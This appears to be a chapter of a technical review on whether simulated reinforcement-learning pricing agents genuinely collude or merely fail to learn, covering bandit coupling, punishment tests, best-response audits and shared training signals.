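A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among actions whose average payoffs it doesn't know. It has no memory of its partner's moves and no discount factor, and it usually estimates each action's payoff by averaging what that action has earned so far. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) studied pairs of bandits in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that cooperation depends on how often the two make the same move.

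Let h be the share of an agent's cooperative rounds in which its partner also cooperated, and d the share of its defecting rounds in which its partner also defected. In the standard matrix, its average payoff is 3h from cooperating and 4 − 3d from defecting. Cooperating therefore looks better when

h + d > 4/3.

If the agents' moves are independent, h is just how often the partner cooperates and d is how often it defects. They add up to 1, so defecting looks better. If the moves always coincide, h and d add up to 2, and cooperating looks better, even to agents that don't know they have a partner.

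How often the moves coincide depends on how random the algorithm is:

- Agents that explore at a constant rate never learn to cooperate in the long run.
- Agents that explore at random and then commit to the better-looking action sometimes do. After one round of exploration, a quarter of pairs commit to cooperation, because both happened to try it. The probability falls exponentially with longer exploration.
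- Two copies of the same deterministic algorithm always learn to cooperate. They make the same move every round, so each compares a payoff of 3 with a payoff of 1.

Identical algorithms are an extreme case, but agents also cooperated when their settings or starting times differed. Douglas and colleagues tested a standard deterministic method that gives rarely tried actions a bonus. When the two agents had different bonus settings, 41 percent of 73,000 games with randomly drawn payoffs ended in cooperation. When one agent started up to 99 rounds before the other, 38 percent of 71,000 games did.

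The first result seems to conflict with Banchio and Mantegazza, whose agents also explore at a constant rate but keep returning to cooperation. The results probably differ because a Q-learner with a fixed learning rate moves every value by the same fraction, so it learns slowly about actions it rarely takes. A bandit averages the payoffs from each action, so the nth payoff has a weight of 1/n. Its larger steps for rarely tried actions make up for updating them less often, so it learns about all its actions at roughly the same speed.

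Whether agents "failed to learn" also depends on the standard. A common one is low regret, which means that in the long run an agent does about as well as the best single price would have done in hindsight. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports that two well-known low-regret algorithms, multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader, reached the Nash price in a simulated market where Q-learners priced high. But it also proves that other low-regret learners can reach arbitrarily high prices when they play each other, so a pair can meet this standard and still be far from the one-shot equilibrium.

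### Does enough learning always lead back to Nash?

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, conclude that high prices in simulations of memoryless Q-learners come from insufficient learning. They prove that, in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and price competition, such agents spend almost all their time at the strict Nash equilibrium if they explore for long enough at a constant, sufficiently small rate. A few well-placed explorations can lead the agents step by step from any other outcome to that equilibrium, but a single exploration can't move them away from it.

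The result depends on exploratory moves being equally likely regardless of the current values. According to Conjeaud, earlier work by Arthur Dolgopolov showed that some cooperation can remain stable in the prisoner's dilemma if agents explore actions that appear better more often.

Simulations may also stop long before the theorem becomes relevant. Xu and Zhao simulated memoryless sellers with ten prices from 0.1 to 1, where 0.1 was the strict Nash price. The sellers explored at random, and did so less often over time. With a discount factor of 0.95, the average final price was above 0.69 at every learning rate up to 0.8, but with a discount factor of 0, it never exceeded 0.20.

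The effect of the discount factor is surprising, because a memoryless seller's strategy can't respond tomorrow to the price its rival sets today. Xu and Zhao explain it through the update rule, which adds the discounted value of the action with the highest estimate to every payoff. In the standard matrix with a discount factor of 0.95, constant mutual defection is worth 20. But if the highest value in an agent's table is 50, even an action that earns nothing is updated towards 47.5.

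Early exploration inflates the values of many prices in this way. A seller that undercuts its rival then earns less than its inflated value estimates, even when it captures the whole market, so it abandons the low price. Its rival eventually does too. If both happen to jump to the same high price after exploration has become rare, they can get stuck there.

Random exploration led memoryless sellers to competitive prices in Calvano and colleagues' market. Xu and Zhao's sellers also explored at random but still ended up well above Nash when the discount factor was high, so Calvano and colleagues' result does not hold for random exploration in general.

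### Learners with memory

Researchers disagree most about agents that remember the last round, because these agents could in principle punish defection. Calvano and colleagues attribute the high prices of patient sellers with memory to strategies that punish price cuts. Asker and colleagues found that a significant part of the price increase also appeared in patient sellers without memory, so that part did not come from punishment.

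Xu and Zhao's simulations support the same conclusion. Adding one round of memory raised prices when the discount factor was below about 0.65 but lowered them when it was above. If the extra memory mainly allowed sellers to enforce high prices, it should have raised prices most at high discount factors, when sellers are patient. Xu and Zhao did not extend their theorem to learners with memory, and they leave open whether the apparent punishments are stable or just another effect of too little learning.

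Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that coupling could also explain the high prices in their audit of sellers with memory, but they did not isolate it as the cause. They describe the result as a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each seller has correct beliefs about what normally happens but has stopped exploring, so it no longer tests its beliefs about what would happen otherwise. They attribute their disagreement with the "genuine" label mainly to the studies having checked different deviations. A one-round price cut may not be profitable even when a longer deviation would be.

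*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that one round of memory also doesn't make Q-learning's assumption of a fixed environment correct, because a partner's next move depends on more than the last round.

The best evidence against a failure to learn comes from Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*. Their agents play the prisoner's dilemma with separate Q-tables and one round of memory, and they never stop exploring or learning. Because the agents keep moving between strategies, the researchers measured how much time they spent in each. For some payoffs and settings, the agents spent more time in cooperative strategies than in defection, which can't be the result of exploration ending too soon.

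Meylahn and Schäfer attribute the pattern to the gap between an agent's values for its two actions. A random run of payoffs can reverse a small gap more easily than a large one, so strategies with larger gaps tend to last longer. They compared the gaps for Pavlov and constant defection to predict which would dominate in each simulation. The predictions scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The rule is only a heuristic, but it suggests that cooperation among learners with memory can be stable even when cooperation among memoryless learners is an artefact.

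### Five tests

These results suggest five changes to training that can help distinguish failed learning from cooperation based on reward and punishment. The table gives the simplest predictions for agents that start with memory.

| Change | If the agents reward and punish | If the agents failed to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Remove memory | Payoffs fall to Nash | Payoffs can stay high |
| Set the discount factor near zero | Payoffs fall to Nash | Payoffs can stay high |
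| Explore more | Cooperation survives moderate exploration | Payoffs fall towards Nash |
| Update all actions at once | Payoffs can stay high | Payoffs fall to Nash |
| Train longer while still exploring | Cooperation keeps returning | Payoffs fall towards Nash |

Removing memory also makes the learning problem much easier. Each seller's table in Calvano and colleagues' original market had 3,375 entries with memory but would have only 15 without it. With the same amount of play, the sellers would try each entry 225 times as often on average. Payoffs could therefore fall because the agents learned better rather than because they lost the ability to punish. A fairer comparison gives both versions about the same number of visits per entry. If payoffs stay high without memory, failed learning is enough to produce high payoffs in that environment, though agents with memory might still reach them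 for a different reason.

Setting the discount factor near zero is most informative when payoffs stay high. Neither Pavlov nor grim trigger, for example, can sustain cooperation in the standard matrix at a discount factor of 0.05, so neither could explain high payoffs there. A fall in payoffs is much weaker evidence, because it also occurred among Xu and Zhao's memoryless sellers, who could not punish one another. Even a sharp threshold is not conclusive. When those sellers explored at a constant rate, prices were close to Nash when the discount factor was below about 0.75 and averaged more than 0.55 when it was above 0.8.

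**Exploring more** can destroy real cooperation before it destroys coupling. Suppose an agent faces a Pavlov partner that makes the opposite of its intended move with probability e. After a round of mutual cooperation, defecting gains 1 now but makes the partner less likely to cooperate next time. In the standard matrix, cooperating is better only if

δ × (1 − 2e) × (2 − 6e) > 1.

Even for an agent with a discount factor of almost 1, this fails once e exceeds about 0.116. Half of all random moves match the intended one, so that threshold corresponds to choosing at random in about 23 percent of rounds. Spontaneous coupling between memoryless agents can persist when up to 42 percent of choices are random. Raising the exploration rate from 0.05 to 0.3 could therefore eliminate Pavlov but leave coupling in place, the opposite of what the table predicts.

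It is safer to explore heavily early in training, reduce exploration gradually and then measure the frozen policies, but this doesn't always work either. Kasberger and colleagues found that more exploration of this kind raised cooperation in some games and lowered it in others. In Douglas and colleagues' bandits, reducing exploration more slowly could bring the agents closer to cooperation by making their moves coincide more often. Both agents should also get the extra exploration, because a one-sided change can lead to exploitation and so no longer test learning. In Conjeaud's simulations, an agent that explored more than its partner could defect while the partner was still cooperating.

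**Updating all actions at once** requires more information than an independent learner normally has. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent needs to see its partner's move and know its own payoffs, but not its partner's, so the agents still don't share a reward. For agents with memory, the designer must also decide what an action not taken would have led to. Defecting, for example, would have led to a different next state, and the update should use that state's value. Calvano and colleagues object that Asker and colleagues' sellers instead expected rivals to behave competitively, which made collusion harder to learn. Prices among patient sellers with memory still stayed above Nash, though well below those of sellers that updated one price at a time. This smaller increase over Nash is better evidence of cooperation than the larger one, because stale values can't easily explain it.

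Training longer can't show whether agents failed to learn if they have stopped exploring. Xu and Zhao proved that memoryless agents without exploration can repeat any matching pair of actions forever, including mutual cooperation. Even with constant exploration, agents that learn by playing each other can keep cycling for far longer than any experiment lasts, so high payoffs after ten times the usual training don't rule out failed learning. A single low score at the end doesn't rule out cooperation either, since Meylahn and Schäfer's agents regularly left cooperative strategies and returned to them. The share of time spent cooperating over a long window is therefore more informative than the final checkpoint. Comparing that share with the share for memoryless agents trained in the same way shows how much memory adds to cooperation.

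## Are the high payoffs held in place by punishment?

Agents that remember past moves can deter each other from defecting, but only if their response to a defection leaves the defector worse off. Calvano and colleagues concluded in 2020 that their simulated sellers had learned to do this. Most later arguments about whether independent learners can really cooperate start from their experiment.

### The pricing experiment

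Two sellers offer similar products and set their prices at the same time in each period. Each unit costs the seller 1, and a seller that charges more than its rival loses some but not all of its customers. The 15 available prices are evenly spaced from 1.43, slightly below the Nash price, to 1.97, slightly above the monopoly price. Each seller's state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible states.

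Each seller is a Q-learner with its own table. The table's starting values are what the seller would earn against a rival that prices at random. At first the seller chooses every price at random, and this exploration shrinks slowly enough for random choices alone to reach each table entry about 20 times. A session ends when neither seller's preferred price in any state has changed for 100,000 periods.

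Across 1,000 sessions with these settings, profits averaged 0.85 on a scale where 0 is the Nash level and 1 is the monopoly level. The two sellers settled on the same constant price in 28 percent of sessions and on different constant prices in 37 percent, and their prices cycled in the rest.

The high profits depended on both patience and memory. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit index fell to 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could be because the list of available prices didn't include the exact Nash price. Sellers without memory also ended up close to the Nash level. These results are consistent with punishment, but other memoryless learners have kept prices high by failing to learn, so the researchers also examined how the sellers responded to a price cut.

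### Forcing one seller to cut its price

In a forced-deviation test, the researchers freeze both policies after training, let the sellers settle on their usual prices, and then override one seller's choice for a single period. They make that seller charge the price that would earn it the most in that period against the rival's usual price. Both sellers then follow their learned policies again.

When one seller cut its price, its rival responded by cutting its own, and the two prices then climbed back to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. The seller that cut first earned more in the first period but less during the price war. Its total discounted profit fell in more than 95 percent of cases, typically by 3 to 4 percent. Calvano and colleagues interpret this as a punishment that lasts just long enough to make cheating unprofitable, followed by a return to cooperation.

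They gave two further reasons for this reading. After a small forced price cut, both sellers set even lower prices in the next period. They argue this would not happen if prices were simply drifting back to a resting point. Across different learning and exploration rates, profits were also higher where the rival's price cut was deeper, with a correlation of 0.76.

They also checked directly whether the sellers were in equilibrium, by calculating the best response to each seller's final policy. In about half of the sessions, both sellers were playing a best response in the states they visited. The average loss from suboptimal choices in those states was only 0.2 percent. Over all 225 states it was 1.8 percent, and the sellers rarely played an equilibrium that held in every state.

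Den Boer and colleagues objected that the published price paths were averages, which could hide many sessions with a different pattern. The audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso settled this in favour of the original result. They trained 1,024 pairs in the same market, stopped their learning, and examined each pair separately. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their usual path in 1,006.

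### Price rises provoke the same response

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises set off price wars, as price cuts do. If price wars punish cheating, a seller should have no reason to start one when a rival raises its price, because the rise sends the seller more customers. They also found that algorithms could settle on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and penalise departures from them.

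Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the upward test by forcing one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level for one period. The rival's price fell in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, and then recovered as it does after a price cut.

A likely explanation is that the sellers charge fairly low prices in almost every unfamiliar state. Calvano and colleagues report that the average policy sets nearly the same, fairly competitive price whenever prices are away from their usual levels. A seller with such a policy would drop its price after a large cut, a small cut or a rise. This would also explain why prices fall further after a small cut.

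Such a response could still deter cheating, because it can make price cuts unprofitable even if it also follows price rises. Epivent and Lambin accept that an equilibrium can include punishment of price rises. Their result shows only that the price war is not a specific reaction to being undercut.

The recovery is even weaker evidence of punishment. Once both policies are frozen, the last pair of prices determines the next pair, so each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state. Prices therefore eventually settle into a repeating cycle, which may be a single pair of prices. In 914 of the audited pairs of policies, or 89 percent, every state led to the same cycle, so prices would have returned to it after any disturbance.

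To see how much of this came from learning, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test on 1,024 pairs of tables filled with random values. These pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70 percent of trials, taking 14 periods on average, compared with 99 percent and five periods for trained pairs. Training made recovery faster and more reliable, but sellers that have learned nothing usually recover too.

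Calvano and colleagues had found much the same thing, with prices returning from every state in 92 percent of sessions. They took this as a sign that the sellers had learned to resume cooperation after exploration disrupted it. The audit treats it as a reason to doubt that punishment is involved. Neither conclusion follows from the recovery alone. Two patient Pavlov players also return to mutual cooperation from every state, yet neither can gain by defecting.

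### Two tests with scripted policies

A table with one period of memory can hold a punishment rule, so the lack of punishment isn't explained by the table being unable to express it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed this by writing two punishing policies by hand in a table of the same size. The first charges the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold, and a cooperative price otherwise. The second punishes forever, using its own Nash price in the previous period as the sign that punishment has begun. Both worked as intended against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods, although this doesn't show that Q-learning could find such a policy.

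The trained sellers also played against a scripted grim trigger. Each match started from cooperative prices, because the script might begin by punishing if the starting prices were random. Of the 2,048 sellers, 77 percent undercut the script within four periods, and it never cooperated with them again.

This is good evidence that most sellers had no general habit of cooperating with a partner that would punish them. It is weaker evidence about whether the sellers themselves punish, because they were the ones cheating. They had also never played against the script in training and could not learn from it during the test.

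### Finding the best possible deviation

High payoffs are secure only if no agent can gain by deviating, so the most informative test is to look for a profitable deviation. The forced-deviation test tries a single period of cheating, usually by one agent, and can miss other deviations that are profitable.

Den Boer and colleagues give a pair of policies for the prisoner's dilemma that shows how forcing only one agent to defect can mislead. Agent A defects only after it was the sole defector, and agent B defects only after it was the sole cooperator. If a researcher forces A to defect, both agents defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. A earns 4 and 1 over these two rounds instead of 3 and 3, which is a loss if the discount factor is above 1/2. This looks like punishment followed by forgiveness, but A never reacts when B defects, so B could earn 4 in every round by always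 defecting. Forcing B to defect would have revealed this.

The second reason is that a longer deviation may pay even when a short one doesn't. Suppose both agents now use B's rule, with a discount factor of 0.4. They cooperate from the start, and each has a discounted payoff of 3 / (1 − 0.4) = 5. To find A's best response, freeze B and list what A can earn in each state:

| Last round | B's next move | A's payoff if it cooperates | A's payoff if it defects |
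|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | 3 | 4 |
| Only B defected | Cooperate | 3 | 4 |
| Only A defected | Defect | 0 | 1 |
| Both defected | Cooperate | 3 | 4 |

Let X be the most A can earn from a state where B is about to cooperate, and Y the most it can earn when B is about to defect. If A cooperates while B cooperates, B will cooperate again. If A defects instead, B defects in the next round, after which it goes back to cooperating whatever A does. So

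X = max(3 + 0.4X, 4 + 0.4Y)

Y = max(0 + 0.4X, 1 + 0.4X) = 1 + 0.4X

Cooperating in every round gives X = 5. Defecting in every round earns A 4 and 1 alternately, so X = 4 + 0.4 × (1 + 0.4X), or about 5.24. A's best response is therefore to always defect, for a best-response gain of about 4.8 percent.

The forced-deviation test would miss this gain. After a forced defection, A returns to its own rule and cooperates while B defects, so A earns 0. In the next round A defects while B cooperates, and the two keep alternating. A's payoff is 4 / (1 − 0.4²), or about 4.76, which is less than 5. The single defection looks unprofitable only because A's own policy responds badly in the rounds that follow.

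In this small game, the gain from deviating disappears once the discount factor is above 1/2. A market with 15 prices offers many more ways to deviate, and some may be profitable even for patient sellers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso searched all these deviations with dynamic programming, which extends the calculation above to 225 states. For each state, it finds the price that maximizes current profit plus the discounted value of the next state, given the rival's frozen policy.

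The one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. The cheater gained an average of 0.035 in profit immediately and lost 0.208 afterwards. But the best deviation raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average, and by 94 percent in the most extreme case. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were playing a best response to their partner.

*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) gives a reason why sellers would deter short deviations but not long ones. Late in training, an agent rarely explores twice in a row. At an exploration rate of 1 percent, for example, it does so about once in 10,000 periods. It therefore tests its policy almost entirely against one-period deviations and has little chance to discover a longer one that is profitable.

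### Can both sets of results be right?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso consider their result consistent with the original finding that about half of the sessions were in equilibrium along the usual path. They interpret the original check as testing whether a seller could gain by changing one choice on that path and then returning to its own policy, whereas in their own calculation the seller can keep deviating.

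That reading may be too generous, because Calvano and colleagues say they compared each policy with a best response, which would normally include longer deviations. Part of the gap could also come from what the percentages measure. If a seller gives up 0.2 percent of its discounted profit with every choice, the losses add up to 0.002 / (1 − 0.95), or 4 percent.

The audit also trained its agents differently, stopping every pair after two million periods and restarting play from random prices every 10,000 periods. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs without restarts and with the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best deviation fell from 17.5 to 10.4 percent. Less complete training seems to explain some of the gain but not all. Five pairs are too few to estimate how many sessions trained by the original rule are in equilibrium. Running the exact calculation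 on several hundred of them would resolve this.

The evidence so far suggests that most pairs of agents deter the simplest form of cheating but leave more elaborate forms profitable, so they are at best a weak case of implicit cooperation.

### How often do learners find a real punishment equilibrium?

With only two prices, researchers can check every possible pair of policies. Den Boer and colleagues gave Q-learning sellers a choice between the Nash price and the monopoly price, which turns the market into a prisoner's dilemma with 256 pairs of policies. As in other versions of the game, the only possible equilibria are always defecting, grim trigger and Pavlov.

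Of 1,000 runs, 41 percent ended with two Pavlov players, 2 percent with two grim triggers and 4 percent with two sellers that always charged the Nash price. The remaining 53 percent did not end in equilibrium. Both sellers charged the monopoly price about 75 percent of the time, so many of the high prices came from pairs that were not in a punishment equilibrium.

Den Boer and colleagues present this as evidence against systematic collusion, but it also shows that independent learners with separate tables often find a stable punishing strategy. The timing suggests that incentives matter as well. They calculate that Pavlov becomes an equilibrium in this market only when the exploration rate falls below about 29 percent. Hardly any pairs played Pavlov before the rate fell that far, and the number that did began to rise soon afterwards.

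*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports a similar result in another simplified market. Its Q-learners learned to punish price deviations, and the most successful ones played the Pavlov strategy. Punishment is easier to identify in these markets because the policies are simple enough to interpret.

The evidence from more advanced learners is mixed. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) replaced the Q-tables with soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks to learn the value of each price and how to choose among them. The sellers could charge any price within a range and maximised average rather than discounted profit. After 50,000 periods, a forced one-period price cut did not pay in 36 percent of tests. When it did, the gain was usually a few hundredths of a percent.

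These small gains make punishment look plausible, but two other figures weaken the case. The share of unprofitable cuts was 41 percent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level, so it did not rise with prices. Profits averaged only about 0.3 on the scale from Nash to monopoly, below the 0.4 that Frick gives for random pricing. The reported tests also covered only one-period cuts, and the audit shows that a longer deviation can gain much more.

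### Retraining one agent against a frozen partner

When a game has too many states to list, the exact best response is hard to calculate, but a retraining test can estimate it. The researcher freezes one agent, resets the other's exploration rate to 100 percent, and lets it learn again. If the retrained agent's payoff rises, it has found a profitable deviation. An unchanged payoff doesn't rule one out, because the agent may have missed it, so the test gives a lower bound on the best-response gain.

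Courthoud tried this in the original market with the list of prices cut to five. The retrained seller learned to earn more against its frozen partner. As a control, he trained and retrained a seller against a partner that always charged the Nash price, and that seller found no better policy.

He proposes the test as a way to detect collusion, arguing that only colluding partners leave something to exploit. This works for the loosely enforced cooperation in his simulations, but it would miss the most secure kind. A patient agent has nothing to gain from retraining against a Pavlov partner, or against one that always defects. An unconditional cooperator, which never punishes, would give the clearest positive result. To tell these cases apart, researchers also need to look at the original payoffs. If those were high, no gain from retraining suggests a stable arrangement, and a large gain suggests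 that nothing enforces them.

Retraining also revealed a false form of punishment, in which a seller that cheats loses profit through its own pricing rather than its rival's response. Courthoud trained sellers that could see only their own last price, in a market where customers reacted more strongly to price differences. Prices still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level. When one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival could not see the cut and kept its own price unchanged. The first seller then cut its price even further before returning to its usual price, and its profits fell.

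A researcher who looked only at the cheater's profits would have concluded that cheating was unprofitable. But when one of these sellers retrained, it learned to exploit the other. In *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025) say that a policy must depend on past behavior for collusion to occur. These sellers' policies did depend on past behavior but did not respond to the rival, so this condition is not sufficient. Forced-deviation tests should therefore report the rival's prices separately from the cheater's.

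### Rematching frozen agents

Calvano and colleagues tested whether a punishment rule also works against strangers by pairing sellers from different sessions and letting them keep learning without exploration. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. They concluded that coordination was almost entirely specific to each pair.

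Because those sellers were still learning, the recovery reflects both what they had already learned and what they learned from the new partner. Rematching sellers after their learning is frozen separates the two. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) ran this test in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, using a version of the market with 20 prices. In training, the profit index ranged from 0.70 to 0.87 depending on the sellers' costs. When sellers from runs that differed only in the seed were matched, profits fell to the Nash level on average and stayed there however long the sellers played. Profits recovered substantially only when the sellers could learn again.

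The individual policies help explain why. Eschenbaum and colleagues show two pairs that had settled on the same high price but responded to a forced cut with different sequences of prices. A seller from one pair was therefore not adapted to the reactions of a seller from the other. Matching the two could lead to several different outcomes, none of which was the high price both had charged before.

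Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same collapse in the 15-price market. They matched frozen sellers at random 2,000 times and averaged over every starting state. The index based on prices fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and in 7 percent of matches the sellers priced below the Nash level. The index was still only 0.138 when they matched only sellers that were used to the same price, so a failure to agree on a price does not fully explain the drop. The sellers' policies did not lead back to a high price with an unfamiliar partner.

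This rules out a cooperative rule that each seller could use with anyone, but it doesn't rule out punishment within the original pairs. The lopsided timetable in the prisoner's dilemma relies on punishment and also fails with new partners.

High profits with unfamiliar rivals are not evidence of punishment either. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let sellers see only their own last price, profits were above the Nash level for some cost levels and stayed almost the same after rematching. These sellers could not respond to a rival at all, so they had no way to deter cheating. Restricting what they saw made their policies simpler and easier to combine.

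### How the list of prices affects the result

Thirteen of the 15 prices in the original market are above the Nash price. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that two sellers choosing at random from these 15 prices would earn an average profit of 0.280, compared with 0.223 at the Nash price. That gives a profit index of about 0.50 before the sellers have learned anything. If the prices were spread evenly around the Nash price, random sellers would earn about a fifth less than the Nash profit.

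The final index of 0.85 is well above the random level, so the list of prices cannot explain all of it. When Calvano and colleagues extended the list down to just below cost, the index remained above 0.60. But part of an above-Nash profit can come from the options the designer provides.

The number of prices matters too, though the studies disagree about how much. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit index of 0.70 with 100 prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. They attribute the fall to exploration being spread over more states, which makes it harder for the sellers to coordinate.

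A simpler explanation may be that sellers with 100 or 200 prices had too little training. The audit trained sellers for two million periods however many prices they had, but a seller's table has 3,375 entries with 15 prices, one million with 100 and eight million with 200. With 200 prices, a seller could not have visited even half of its entries. If the audit used the original starting values, sellers with 100 or 200 prices may have kept charging the price those values favoured, which is the best price against a rival that chooses at random. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that this price is about 1.58 in this market, and it scores 0.24. Staying at that price would also explain why the audit's results barely varied between runs, with a standard deviation below 0.003.

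In that case, prices are low on fine-grained lists because the agents haven't learned enough, which is little evidence about punishment. A fairer comparison would train the agents for longer as the table grows, then repeat the best-response calculation for each list.

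## Could a shared signal be hidden in the training set-up?

Punishment can only explain cooperation between agents that are separate. In many experiments, one program trains all the agents and connects them in ways that can't be seen from their payoffs. Programmers usually do this because one neural network takes less computation to train than a hundred, and because an agent learns faster from everyone's experience than from its own alone. But the agents may then cooperate in ways they would not if separate owners had trained them.

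### Rewards that include the group

The most direct shared signal is a group term in the reward. Suppose each agent in the standard matrix receives its own payoff plus w times its partner's. Cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, so it changes the agent's reward by 3w − 1. If w is above 1/3, cooperating is better whatever the partner does, and the game is no longer a dilemma.

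Group terms can also enter through normalisation, the rescaling of rewards that keeps learning stable. Dividing every reward by a fixed number keeps the rewards separate, but subtracting the group's average in each round makes each agent's reward depend on the others' payoffs. With two agents, each reward becomes half the difference between the agent's payoff and its partner's. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection then both give 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −2. This turns the game into pure competition, so a shared signal can also prevent cooperation that separate learners would have reached.

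### One policy for every agent

Agents with separate rewards often share a value table or a neural network, which is known as parameter sharing. To see the effect, let agent A cooperate with probability p and agent B with probability q. A's average payoff in the standard matrix is

V_A = 1 − p + 3q.

If A alone raises p by 0.1, its payoff falls by 0.1. If both agents take their probabilities from the same table, the change also raises q by 0.1, which adds 0.3 to A's payoff, so A gains 0.2 overall.

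Whether the agents learn to cooperate depends on the update rule. They will if the rule keeps any change to the table that raises the average payoff. A standard policy gradient credits each agent's payoff only to that agent's own action, so it still pushes agents without memory towards defection. Q-learners that share a table and never explore make the same move whenever they are in the same state, so they estimate a higher value for cooperating, as identical bandit algorithms do. Bertrand and colleagues' proof that Q-learners can reach Pavlov also relies on a shared table.

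Exploration weakens this link, because separate random moves let the agents discover what a lone defector earns. Douglas and colleagues' condition for agents that average their payoffs gives a rough limit. Suppose the shared policy cooperates in half of all rounds, and each agent independently makes the opposite move with probability e. The two moves match with probability (1 − e)² + e², and cooperating looks better to the agents only if this is above 2/3. So e must be below about 0.21, which means each agent chooses at random in less than about 42 percent of rounds.

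In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) tested exploration in 900 agents on a grid, each playing the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Each agent's reward was its own average payoff, but all 900 used one deep Q-network and learned from one pool of experience. The network's only inputs were the last moves of the agent and its neighbours. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 and mutual defection gave each 0, while a lone defector got 1 + D and a lone cooperator got −D.

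After 95,000 rounds of training, Weng and Lee stopped the learning and measured cooperation for another 5,000. They used 30 seeds for each setting. Cooperation fell steadily as they increased either D or the amount of exploration during training. Changing the network size, the discount factor or the optimiser didn't prevent the decline. Their criterion for successful cooperation was modest, requiring 55 percent of moves to be cooperative when random play would give 50 percent.

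To test the effect of sharing a network, Weng and Lee randomly divided the agents into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. Cooperation became less sensitive to exploration and partly recovered when exploration was high, so they conclude that sharing makes cooperation fragile. However, the grouped agents cooperated so much less overall that Weng and Lee had to lower their criterion for cooperation to 15 percent. This suggests that the shared network had been supporting much of the cooperation.

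The comparison is confounded because each of the ten networks also learned from only a tenth as much experience. The study has no condition with fully separate agents. A better test would train 900 separate networks, each for long enough to get as much experience as the shared one.

Missing information is a more plausible cause of the decline than Weng and Lee's explanation, which is that the network has to represent too many conflicting situations. The network is unlikely to be too small, since five yes-or-no inputs allow only 32 situations and it has 96 hidden units. When the researchers added the current exploration level and the stage of training to the inputs, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. All the agents followed the same schedule, so these two added inputs also act as a common clock. The loss of matching moves may contribute too, but the experiments don't isolate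 its effect.

### Critics, pooled experience and random numbers

Many algorithms train an agent's policy using a critic, a second network that estimates future rewards. Some critics take every agent's observations and actions as input during training. If such a critic predicts only one agent's payoff, that agent's reward is still separate, but the agent learns with information that an independent learner would not have. If the critic predicts the group's total payoff and the agent learns from that prediction, the reward is shared.

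Agents with separate networks may also share a store of experience. When A defects while B cooperates, the store records that defecting earned 4 and cooperating earned 0, and both agents can learn from both records. This keeps their value estimates similar, so they are more likely to change their behavior at the same time, much as if they shared a table.

Common random numbers can have the same effect. If two agents draw their exploratory moves from identical random streams, they try cooperation at the same time, so neither loses reward by cooperating alone. A programmer can accidentally cause this by giving every agent the same seed. Using the same seeds for two experimental conditions, as Sharma did, is harmless as long as the agents within each run explore independently.

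### A worked case: the energy market

The local energy market in *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* combines several of these channels. Eight simulated sites, including a hospital, a shopping mall and a solar farm, trade electricity with each other or with a utility over 24 hourly rounds. In the decentralised version, each site has its own policy and its own critic, and the sites don't negotiate or exchange messages. Each agent's reward is

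reward = base reward × (1 + group factor × contribution) − penalties.

The base reward includes both the agent's trading results and a bonus for reducing the whole grid's imbalance. The group factor combines measures of the whole system's performance, and the contribution measures how much the agent helped. One penalty, for trading with the utility, also grows with the grid's imbalance.

Suppose an agent has a base reward of 10 and a contribution of 0.5. If the other agents' behavior raises the group factor from 0.4 to 0.8, the agent's reward rises from 12 to 14 even if its own behavior doesn't change. The reward is therefore shared, although each agent learns only from its own data.

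The training procedure may add another connection. It runs each experiment ten times in parallel and periodically copies the networks from the most successful runs. If success means total reward, as the reported scores suggest, this selects groups of agents that do well together.

The agents also see public signals, including the latest market price, the volume traded, the utility's prices and the grid's energy balance. The designers add ten indicators of the system's health, including congestion, total welfare and a "coordination score" that measures how closely supply matches demand.

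The paper reports that the best decentralised agents reached 99.2 percent of a central controller's reward, but that figure compares the highest rewards. The average reward was 2,998 for the decentralised agents and 3,143.9 for the controller, a ratio of 95 percent, and their coordination scores were about 0.7 and 0.9 respectively. Total welfare was higher without the controller, but the welfare formula multiplies price by quantity, and the average price was more than twice as high. All the results come from a single seed.

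How much a central critic mattered depended on the algorithm. For soft actor-critic, the average reward fell from 3,158 to 55 when separate local critics replaced a central one with information about all the agents. For the algorithm that did best without central training, the same change reduced the average reward only from 3,097 to 2,998.

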